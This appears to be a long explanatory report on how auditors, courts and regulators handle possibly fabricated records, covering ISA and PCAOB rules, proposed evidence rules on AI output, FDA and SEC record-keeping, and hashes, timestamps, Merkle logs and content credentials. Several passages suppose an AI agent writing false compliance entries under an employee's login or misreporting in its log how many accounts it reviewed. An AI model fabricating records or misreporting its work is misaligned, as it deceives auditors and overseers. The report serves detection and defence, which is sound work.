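Comments on the draft close on 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards and early 2028 for a revised ISA 505, the standard on confirmations. The board proposes that the new evidence standard take effect at least 18 months after approval, which would mean mid-2029 at the earliest. A company with a calendar financial year would then have its first audit under the new rules for 2030, with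 an opinion in early 2031, and language models have improved greatly over much shorter periods.

The IAASB has moved faster on auditors' own AI tools and in November published the first of four guides on managing their quality, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026).

### The American rule on outside information

US auditors of public companies follow a different standard, AS 1105. They need not be experts in document authentication, but they must respond if conditions suggest that a document is not authentic. In June 2024 the PCAOB added paragraph .10A, which applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so many auditors are using it for the first time on 2026 accounts.

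The paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from outside and then passed to the auditor, such as purchase orders, shipping documents and records of cash receipts. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) reproduces its two steps:

1. The auditor obtains an understanding of where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, including the nature of any changes made before the auditor saw it.
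2. The auditor tests whether the company has modified the information and evaluates the effect of any changes, or else tests the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

This goes further than the international rule because the auditor does not have to wait for a warning sign. Commenters had asked for guidance on the second step, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approved the rule, had encouraged the PCAOB to provide it. The policy statement of September 2025 made the step optional in some cases. If an auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable, the PCAOB will not treat the lack of separate testing as a breach in inspections or enforcement.

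Auditors base that conclusion on the assessed risk of misstatement, the importance of the information to their plan, and the results of certain procedures, including the first step. The PCAOB's staff then published three worked cases in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025). The cases use "remote" as US accounting rules on contingencies do, to mean a slight chance.

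### PDF invoices in bulk

In the staff's first case, an auditor is testing operating expenses and has assessed the risk of misstatement as lower. The expenses consist of many transactions with vendors unrelated to the company, each a small fraction of the total. The auditor selects some of the transactions and obtains the vendors' invoices from the company as PDFs. Vendors send these invoices electronically, and the company uploads them to its repository without processing or changing them. Because the risk is lower, each invoice matters little, and the process is simple, the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that the invoices were modified in a way that made them unreliable, and does no separate testing.

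The weak point in this reasoning is the step from each invoice to all of them. Suppose the company records 20,000 invoices averaging $2,500, for total expenses of $50 million, and each invoice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fake. If fakes occur independently, the auditor should expect about 20, worth $50,000 in total, which is 0.1% of expenses and too little to matter.

But an invoice also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fake at a company with a 99% chance of having no fakes and a 1% chance that somebody has generated 2,000 of them. If somebody has, the fakes total $5 million, or 10% of expenses. A single invoice is equally small, and equally likely to be genuine, at both companies.

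Sampling would not solve the problem. In the bad case, a random sample of 60 invoices has a 99.8% chance of including at least one fake, and includes six on average. But the auditor would find that the fakes match the ledger, because whoever made them also had them entered there. The PCAOB warns about this nonsampling risk in its standard on sampling.

Somebody with a template and a spreadsheet could already fake 2,000 invoices quickly, but hundreds of supposedly unrelated vendors would share a layout, which an auditor might notice after seeing a few. A language model can give each vendor its own layout, wording and payment terms. This makes it more likely that a company will fabricate invoices on this scale, though nobody has measured how much more likely.

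The staff's conclusion still seems reasonable for the case they chose. A 1% chance may well count as remote, and it is below the 5% audit risk in the earlier example. Managers who want their results to look better usually understate expenses, so fake bills mostly serve theft or tax evasion. Paying a fake bill into an unfamiliar account also leaves a bank record. The auditor does need to ask how likely it is that somebody at this company has produced false invoices in bulk, which is different from the chance that one invoice is false.

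The conclusion would be much less reliable where invoices bring money in. A contractor that bills a government department for its costs gains from every extra invoice, and so does a company that borrows against what its customers owe, as in the alleged telecoms fraud. Each document can still be small and the process simple, as in the staff's example, but the risk is higher, so an auditor who applied the same reasoning would reach the wrong answer.

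### Altered documents and invented ones

Paragraph .10A is mainly about modification. If somebody altered a document after the company received it, the auditor can in principle find the original and compare the two. An invoice fabricated inside the company would pass a test for modification, because there is no outside original and the copy in the company's repository matches the copy the auditor receives.

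The paragraph does not strictly apply to such an invoice, because the company never received it from an external source. But the auditor does not know this and will treat it as a vendor's document.

The first step could expose fabricated invoices if the auditor traced the sampled invoices back to the messages in which they arrived. A general description of the process, such as "vendors email their invoices and we upload them", would not expose them, because it may be accurate for genuine invoices even if anyone with upload rights can add others. Testing controls may also work better here than testing the documents. If the repository accepts files only from the mail system and records who sent them, an employee cannot quietly add an invoice they made themselves.

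Four false records show how differently these tests work:

| Record | Authentic, as the IAASB describes it? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A real vendor's invoice on which someone at the company raised the amount | No, because of the alteration | Comparison with the original message or the vendor's copy |
| An invoice that the company made in a real vendor's name | No, because the vendor did not issue it | Asking the vendor; there is no original to compare |
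| An invoice for work never done, from a firm that an employee secretly owns | Yes, since the firm did issue it | Evidence about the work or the firm's ownership; the vendor would confirm the invoice |
| An access review that a manager signed without doing it | Yes, since the manager did sign it | The database's own history of changes |

In the staff's other two cases, the auditor relies more on comparison. In the second, the auditor checks recorded revenue against cash receipts that the company obtained through an automatic feed from its bank. The company's system converts the feed into another format, so the staff consider testing necessary. The auditor can compare a selection of receipts with the bank statements or test the controls over the feed. The comparison depends on the reliability of the statements, which the company downloaded from its online banking portal. The staff assume that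 the auditor has already found them reliable in the audit of cash.

In the third case, the company supplies a file of tax rates and the auditor checks them against the tax authorities' websites. The PCAOB staff say this needs no further testing under .10A because the procedure itself establishes reliability. This is the strongest of the three examples because the auditor uses a source the company does not control, so a forger gains nothing by making the company's file look more convincing.

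### SOC 2 and other non-financial assurance

All these rules were written for audits of financial statements, but SOC 2 examinations come under the AICPA's attestation standards. So neither the deletion from ISA 240 nor paragraph .10A binds a SOC 2 examiner, and the AICPA would have to make any similar change itself.

ISAE 3000, the international standard for most other assurance work, has its own version of the old principle. The examiner may accept records as genuine if there is no reason to believe otherwise, unless the engagement is about whether documents are genuine. The examiner must also consider whether information is reliable. The AUASB's summary of the August proposals lists consequential changes to several audit and quality management standards, but none to ISAE 3000. The deletion may still have some influence, because the AUASB says ISAE 3000 refers generally to the auditing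 standards as possible guidance, even though they do not apply.

The stricter rules are therefore arriving first in financial audits, where auditors need them less because they can check doubtful records against a ledger. SOC 2 examiners have no ledger to check against, so assuming that records are genuine probably does the most harm in their examinations.

Financial audits cover some of this work indirectly. A company may forward its payroll processor's SOC 1 report to its own auditor as a PDF, which appears to make the report outside information in electronic form under .10A. The auditor might then check that the company has not altered the report, for instance by getting a copy straight from the processor. That would show whether the company had deleted an exception, but the access review described in the report could still be fabricated.

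## What courts and regulators require of records

In a US jury trial, the judge first decides whether the jury may see a record, and the jury then decides what it proves. The judge's test is easy to pass, so a well-made fabrication would often get through. Some regulators tell companies in advance how to make and store records. Their rules are much more useful for detecting a record that someone altered or backdated than one that was false from the start.

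### Getting a record into a US federal court

Suppose attackers break into the payroll-software company through an old account, a customer sues, and the company offers its record of the June access review to show that it was careful. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the company must authenticate the record by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the company says it is. The judge need not believe that the record is genuine. A manager's testimony that they signed it will usually be enough.

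The company must also satisfy the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for routine business records. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a party authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of a live witness, after giving the other side notice. A certificate for copied data usually relies on a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes.

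| Rule | What the party offering the record must show | How a fabricated review could get through |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record is what the party claims | A manager lies or misremembers |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate that the system behind the record produces accurate results | The system accurately exports a false entry that somebody typed |
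| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the source data | A copy of a fabricated file matches perfectly |
| 803(6) | Someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time, and the business routinely made and kept such records | A records manager vouches for the routine without knowing whether this review took place |

The business-records exception is the hardest of these for an AI-written record to satisfy honestly. If a model invented the sign-off, nobody with knowledge supplied the information, and a review generated in November fails the timing condition. But once a records manager certifies that the conditions hold, the other side has to show that the record is untrustworthy. An opponent can also use the company's own records against it without meeting the exception's conditions, because the hearsay rule does not cover a party's own statements when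 they are offered against that party.

A low threshold for admitting records makes more sense in court than in an audit because the opposing party in court wants to discredit the record. The customer's lawyers can demand the original file and its editing history, and question the manager under oath. An audit has no opposing party, so an auditor who accepted whatever a court would admit would be doing so without most of a trial's safeguards.

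### Proposed Rule 707 on AI output

Proposed Rule 707 covers output that a party openly presents as the work of AI, such as a program's conclusion that nobody had misused an old account. If a human expert gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require the party to show that the opinion came from sufficient facts and reliable methods. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies if a technician who knows nothing about the program prints out the answer. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that printout.

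After public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, declined in May to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It rewrote the text so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as validation studies, could be enough. The new version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

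Supporters of the proposed rule, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, say that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That objection is weakest when no expert testifies, and the committee wants the rule to cover those cases.

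Another objection, from the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), is that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Critics feared that it would allow AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's reply seems right, and the revised text's presumption in favour of an expert weakens the objection further.

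Rule 707 would do little about fabricated compliance records, because minutes and sign-offs report events that a witness can describe without being an expert. The rule might apply if an AI agent performed an access review and judged which contractors no longer needed access.

### Draft Rule 901(c) on suspected fabrication

The committee has a separate working draft, Rule 901(c), for items that one side suspects AI fabricated. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item, in whole or in part. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, and a witness vouching for it would not ordinarily be enough. The draft covers text as well as images and recordings. The committee has not approved the draft but is keeping it ready in case courts need it.

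Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, warned that a judge could admit a deepfake under Rule 901's mild standard and the jury could then believe it. The argument for waiting is that few such disputes have reached the courts. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 15 of 931 federal judges said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

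The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

People are also poor at telling authentic evidence from AI-generated evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 items as authentic or AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training did not help. They too often judged genuine text to be AI-generated, so a jury might reject a genuine access review. The three researchers propose shifting the burden of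 proof to the party offering the item once the challenger has a specific reason for suspicion, which is a lower initial threshold than the committee's.

The difference could decide many cases. Suppose 1% of records are fabricated, and a suspicious creation date appears on 60% of the fabricated ones and 5% of the genuine ones. A suspicious date then raises the chance of fabrication from 1% to about 11%. That is a specific reason for suspicion, but a reasonable person could hardly find fabrication from it alone, so the challenge would probably fail under the committee's draft. The easier test would let it proceed, but would also lead to about 50 inquiries into genuine records for every 6 into fabricated ones. Real challengers often know more than the date, for example because the minutes list them as attending the meeting.

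Capra has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, known use of generative AI by the party offering the item, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. AI use is weak evidence against a compliance record, but independent evidence that contradicts the record is much stronger.

Oddly, the draft would apply different standards to identical forgeries depending on how somebody made them. A forged review could trigger the higher standard if a model invented it, but would face only the ordinary test if somebody typed it by hand. The challenger may be unable to tell how it was made.

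### The English presumption about computers

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that the computer was working properly. According to Computer Weekly, Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, recommended relying on a presumption instead.

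Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* recounts how the Post Office argued for a legal change and then benefited from it, because it did not have to prove that its Horizon accounting system worked. Horizon, introduced in 1999, showed shortfalls at local branches. Between 2000 and 2015, courts convicted more than 700 of the sub-postmasters who ran those branches. Sub-postmasters who blamed the software had to find evidence of faults in a system that the Post Office controlled.

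In its consultation *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. The consultation has closed, but as of September 2026 the ministry's page showed no outcome.

The presumption that a computer was working correctly fits an AI agent's log even less well. An agent could read 200 accounts and report 412 without breaking down in any ordinary sense, so the log could be false while the computer was working correctly. US law puts more of the burden on the party that offers the output. Under Rule 901(b)(9), that party can authenticate the output by showing that the system produces an accurate result, but the showing only has to meet Rule 901's low standard.

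### Storage rules for brokers

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep many of their records for three or six years. Firms used to have to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been able to keep a full audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must let the firm re-create the original.

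Suppose a supervisor has to review a sample of trades each month. If someone rewrote the June record in November, unalterable storage would still hold the original, and an audit trail would show the change. If someone first created the June record in November, the system's timestamp would show the November date, as long as nobody could reset the clock.

But if the supervisor skipped the review, had a model write it up and filed the result on 30 June, both systems would preserve a false record. The audit-trail rule covers final records, not every draft, so the trail might not show that a model wrote it. The rule does prevent the company from secretly improving its account after an investigation starts, so investigators can compare the fixed record with emails and trading data.

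### Drug-manufacturing records

US drug rules go further by regulating how companies create records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, requires companies to validate their systems, limit access, and keep computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that do not hide earlier entries. Each electronic signature must belong to one person and state its meaning, such as review or approval. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including audit trails, but its manufacturing rules separately require complete batch records.

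The FDA also expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate (ALCOA). Suppose an operator skips the 2 p.m. cleaning of a mixing tank and a language model writes the log entry.

| Principle | When it would expose the entry | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The model has its own account, so the log shows that no person made the entry | The model writes under the operator's login |
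| Legible | Never; models write clearly | Always |
| Contemporaneous | The model writes the entry the next morning | The model writes it at 2 p.m. |
| Original | The inspector asks for the cleaning equipment's own data and there is none | The written entry is the only record anyone keeps |
| Accurate | The water meter shows no flow | Nothing independent measured the cleaning |

The timing of log entries used to be a better safeguard against fabrication than it is now. People who fabricate records often do it in batches before an inspection, which leaves a cluster of late entries in the audit trail. A model connected to the log could fabricate an entry every day on schedule. The company should therefore give any AI agent a separate account, and inspectors should compare the agent's entries with equipment data that the agent cannot edit.

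### The Purolea warning letter

The clearest enforcement case involving AI-written compliance documents is an FDA warning letter of 2 April 2026 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to cite misuse of AI in drug manufacturing as a violation in itself. Earlier AI-related letters concerned whether an AI system was a medical device that needed FDA oversight, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

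During an inspection in October 2025, the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, that is, without showing that its manufacturing process reliably produced what it should. The company said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent, in the FDA's words to the company, "never told you it was required" (quoted in Axendia, 2026).

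The FDA's warning letter to Purolea objected that the company had not properly reviewed documents written by AI. These documents were instructions and templates, so the letter is not an example of AI fabricating records of work that nobody did. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) explains that the FDA does not prohibit AI in this work, but expects companies to validate AI tools for their purpose and document the validation.

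Arnall Golden Gregory's *Won't Get Fooled Again* reports that the inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and that the company had not tested finished products for microbes before releasing them. Inspectors could see the filth no matter how well a model had written the procedures. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association, sees the letter as the start of enforcement after several years of guidance. That may be right, but one letter about a factory in this condition is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a company that used AI the same way but kept a cleaner factory.

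### Liability when nobody read the record

Someone who knowingly gives a federal agency a fabricated record may commit a crime whether or not a model wrote it. Blame is harder to assign when an employee asks a model to summarise the June review and submits the summary unread, including a sign-off the model invented. Liability then depends on what the employee knew or should have known.

| Law | State of mind required | The unread invention |
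|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001, false statements to the US government | Knowing and wilful | Usually no offence, unless the employee deliberately avoided the truth |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1519, falsifying records to obstruct a federal matter | Knowing, with intent to obstruct | Very unlikely to be an offence |
| US False Claims Act, civil liability for false claims on public money | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Possible liability |
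| UK Companies Act 2006, section 501, misleading a company's auditor | Knowing or reckless | Possible offence if the employee saw the risk and ignored it |
| SEC Rule 13b2-1, falsifying a public company's accounting records | No proof of intent needed in a civil case | Possible liability if the employee acted unreasonably |

The excuse that the model made a mistake gets weaker each time someone uses it. An employee who submits a summary unread may be careless if they have never seen the tool invent anything. If a company found two invented sign-offs in March and still let staff submit summaries unread in June, its conduct looks much more like recklessness.

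Companies can also change what employees sign. Someone who uploads a summary may honestly believe it is true, but if the form also requires a statement such as "I read this review and compared it with the account list", an employee who did neither knows that statement is false. This would not stop a determined liar, but it would make it harder to submit a model's work unread and claim ignorance later.

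Under US drug law, a drug made in breach of manufacturing rules counts as adulterated even if nothing is wrong with it. Shipping it across state lines is a misdemeanour, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Park* (1975), they can also charge managers who had the authority to prevent the violation.

These laws protect SOC 2 evidence much less. An employee who sends a false access review to a private examiner usually makes no statement to the government, so section 1001 would not normally apply. Prosecutors could consider wire fraud, but they would have to prove intent to defraud. If a model made up the record and the employee sent it without reading it, the customer would probably have to sue for breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation, and would first have to discover that the review never took place.

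## Signatures, timestamps and tamper-evident logs

Companies can use cryptography to make records hard to alter or backdate. Most of the methods are decades old and need little computing power. With them, an auditor can check who signed a file, whether anyone has changed it since, and by what date it existed. These checks don't show that the managers actually did the June access review, so a signed and timestamped record of it could still be fabricated.

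### Hashes

A hash is a short value computed from a file. Parties in US courts use hashes to authenticate copied files. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, always produces 32 bytes, however large the file is. If someone changes "three accounts removed" to "two accounts removed" in the June review, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. In practice, nobody can construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

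Suppose the company sends the auditor a hash of the review file in July and the file itself in January. The auditor hashes the file, and if the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed since July. But if the company keeps both the file and the hash, anyone who edits the file can also replace the hash, so someone else has to hold the hash.

Hashes also hide a record's contents, though less well when the record is short. A competitor who suspects that a record reads "access reviewed, no issues" can hash that phrase and compare the results. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same problem with email addresses, which an attacker can guess and hash. A company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it, and keeping the string with the file.

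### Signatures

A digital signature links a hash to a key. The manager has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign the June review, the manager's software computes

s = Sign(private key, H(review))

where H is the hash function. The auditor hashes the file again and runs Verify(public key, H(review), s), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed that exact hash. The auditor learns whose key it is from a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the link between a public key and a name.

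A valid signature shows that someone with access to the manager's key signed the file. What the auditor can conclude from this depends on who had access. If the key is on a hardware token that the manager carries, a forger needs the token. If a compliance platform holds every manager's key and signs whenever someone clicks "approve", the auditor is relying on the platform's record of who clicked, and an AI agent working under the manager's login could also have clicked.

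The auditor should also check what the signature covers. If the manager signed only a one-page summary, someone could later replace the supporting account list without invalidating the signature. The signed file should contain the list and the tickets, or at least their hashes.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything with it, and the forgeries pass the same check as genuine signatures. The owner can have the certificate revoked after discovering the theft, but the auditor then needs to know which signatures were made before the theft. The date typed in the file can't show this, since the thief can type any date.

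The right person can hold the key and still sign a false statement. The audit firm's signature on the report for Ziina, the Delve client, could show customers which firm issued the report, but not whether the firm had tested anything.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp gives a file a date that the company cannot choose. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard method. The method relies on a time-stamping authority, an outside service with a trustworthy clock.

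1. The company hashes the signed June review and sends the hash to the authority, usually with a random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
3. The company checks the signature, the hash and the random number, then stores the reply, called a token, with the review.

The essential content of the token is

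token = Sign(authority's private key, [H(review), time, serial number])

The timestamping authority never sees the review. Under the protocol, it may not examine the hash beyond checking its length, or identify the requester in the token. This keeps the record confidential, but the authority can therefore vouch only for the time.

The token shows that the review existed before the time stated, but not how long before. If someone invents the June review on 20 November, just before the auditor arrives, they can get a valid token dated 20 November. The company can then say that the managers did the review in June but nobody remembered to timestamp it until later. To rule this out, the auditor has to agree a deadline in advance, such as a week after the end of the quarter, and treat a late token as a missing one.

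A company could also timestamp two versions of the review record on 30 June, one admitting that the managers skipped half the list and one claiming a full review, and later show the auditor whichever suits it. Both timestamps would be genuine. The timestamping authority does not have to publish a list of what it has stamped, so the auditor might never learn of the other version.

Sometimes the auditor also needs to know the earliest date a record could have existed, for instance to stop a contractor from reusing last year's photograph of a repaired door. The auditor can send out a random number on 24 June and require it to appear in the picture. If the photograph also has a timestamp from 7 July, somebody made the image between those dates. This stops the contractor from reusing an old photograph, but a forger with an image generator can still add the number to a fake.

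Timestamps largely solve the problem of stolen signing keys. Adams and colleagues recommend timestamping a signature within minutes or hours of making it. If a manager signs a record in June and reports the key stolen in September, the auditor can still accept the signature because its timestamp is earlier than the key's revocation. Signatures made between the theft and its discovery remain doubtful.

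Someone who steals a timestamping authority's signing key can produce backdated tokens for anyone, so a signature made with that key is no longer enough to show that a token is genuine. The authority's records of what it issued may help separate real tokens from false ones. Getting tokens from two authorities is a simpler safeguard, since a forger would need both keys.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

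Timestamps protect records one at a time. A hash chain protects a whole sequence by including the previous hash in each new one:

h₁ = H(record₁)
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ)

The symbol || means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes the March review, its hash changes, and so does every later hash in the chain. An auditor who wrote down the June value can therefore detect any later change to the records up to June. If nobody outside the company has written down a value, the company can change the March review and recompute the rest of the chain. A chain is also slow to check, because showing that an early record belongs to a log of a million entries can mean working through nearly all of them.

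A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter checks, by hashing records in pairs, then pairs of hashes, until a single hash called the root remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree for public logs of website certificates. For a single record d, and for a list D of n records, the tree hash (MTH) is

MTH({d}) = H(0x00 || d)
MTH(D) = H(0x01 || MTH(first k records) || MTH(other n − k records))

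where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

For a year of quarterly access reviews, let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the March, June, September and December reviews. Then

g = H(0x01 || a || b)
h = H(0x01 || c || d)
root = H(0x01 || g || h)

To show that the June review is in the log, the company gives the auditor the file and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes a and h. The auditor hashes the file to get b, combines a and b to get g, combines g and h, and compares the result with the root. The auditor does not need to see the other three reviews. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

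A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. In July the log had two entries and its root was g. If the auditor kept g, the company needs to supply only h in December. The auditor combines g and h, gets the new root, and knows that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the first two entries. For a log of n entries, the proof has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for the log of about a million.

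An inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the latest on its subject. If the company found a mistake in the June review and logged a correction in August, it could still give the auditor a valid proof for the June version. For now the auditor has to read all the company's entries. Valsorda is working with others on an index that would prove that a list of entries is complete, and expected it to be ready for production by the end of 2026.

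### Witnesses and monitors

A dishonest log operator can keep two logs, showing one to the auditor and the other to customers. The proofs from each log would verify against that log's own root. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Newer public logs guard against conflicting histories with witnesses, which are independent services that countersign the log's root. A witness stores the last root it saw from a log and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting histories, and readers reject any root without enough witness signatures.

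The number of witness signatures needed depends on how much the sets of witnesses that different readers rely on must overlap. If readers require signatures from k of n witnesses, an operator can show them two different histories only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. With two of three, at least one witness would have to be dishonest. With three of ten, the formula gives a negative number, so the operator could show one history to three honest witnesses and another to three different ones. Valsorda proposes that people who check the log under such a rule should see signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any eight must include at least one of the three that another reader relied on.

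The independence of witnesses matters as much as their number. Valsorda's demonstration service, a directory of encryption keys, requires signatures from two of three witnesses. But Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, its witness could sign two conflicting histories, and each history could get its second signature from a different honest witness. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but a compliance platform that runs a log should not also run a witness that counts towards the required number of signatures.

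Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses do not judge whether an entry is true. Finding false entries requires a monitor, someone who reads the log and can recognise them. For website certificates, the domain owner can do this because they know which certificates they requested. The closest equivalent for an access review is the manager named in it, who could get an email whenever somebody logs a review in their name. This would expose a forgery made without the manager's knowledge, but not one the manager had agreed to.

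Running such a log takes little effort or money. Valsorda added one to the directory, with witnesses and privacy protection, in fewer than 500 lines of code. Collecting the signatures takes less than a second, and the public witnesses charge nothing. Independent witnesses are harder to find. Transparency.dev counts 15 dedicated witness devices held by volunteers around the world, but a single team at Google is responsible for all of them.

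Public logs are already widely used for software and encryption keys. The standard download command for the Go programming language checks an inclusion proof for every package. WhatsApp keeps a log of its users' encryption keys, and the internet company Cloudflare checks that the log's successive versions are unique and in order, according to Galicer, Meunier and Lewi in *Auditing Key Transparency*. In both examples, software can check every entry automatically when somebody relies on it, an advantage that compliance records lack.

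### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea to signed statements of any kind through a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). In June 2026 it published the design as a standards-track document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026). They wrote it for software suppliers, whose customers want to know what a program contains and who tested it, but it can also be used for audit reports and statements about other products.

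To log the June review under SCITT, the company signs a statement containing the review or just its hash, and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The auditor can check the receipt without contacting the service. The registration policy might require every statement to name a control and a quarter, which would make gaps easy to find.

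The designers acknowledge that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement, which may be false. The order of entries may differ from the order of signing. Issuers can also leave statements out, so Birkholz and colleagues advise users to reject any signed statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

That advice works for documents the company wants the auditor to accept, such as the June review, but not for documents it would rather hide, because a log can't show an event that nobody entered. The auditor can notice a missing June review because one was due, but if the log contains no security incidents, the auditor can't tell whether none occurred or the company didn't record them.

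SCITT is at an early stage. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which specifies how software should communicate with a transparency service, was still a draft in May. SCITT's most promising use in assurance may be for auditors' own reports. If audit firms registered the hash of every SOC 2 report, a customer could confirm in seconds that nobody had altered the PDF. If the entries also named the firm, anyone could count how many reports it signed each month and ask whether it had enough staff to do the testing.

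### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed record of a file's origin, attached to the file. It can record what made the file and when, how it was edited, and whether AI was involved. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, maintains the specification. According to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the current version, 2.4, covers PDFs and common Office files as well as images, video and audio, so in principle it could cover most compliance evidence.

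In February 2026, C2PA reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. By 14 May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme, which began in June 2025 and tests whether a product implements the standard correctly and securely. The smaller figure is the more useful measure of adoption for an auditor, who needs to know whether a credential comes from a product that somebody has assessed.

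A tool that checks C2PA credentials can return three results, and their names are slightly misleading. "Trusted" means the credential is intact and the signer is on C2PA's list. "Valid" means the credential is intact but the signer may not be on the list, so a forger using their own certificate could get this result. The third means the tool found no credential.

Credentials will often be missing from audit files even when everyone is honest. C2PA warns that taking a screenshot, or re-exporting a file through a tool that removes metadata, can strip the credentials, and much compliance evidence consists of screenshots and exports. C2PA suggests adding watermarks and stored fingerprints so that software can reconnect a stripped file with its credentials, but acknowledges that people can defeat watermarks and that fingerprint matching is inexact.

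Products also issue credentials they should not. In August 2025 the camera maker Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within days an owner, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) describes how the camera would sign a photograph made up mostly of an image from a second camera without credentials. The same method could produce a signed version of an AI-generated picture.

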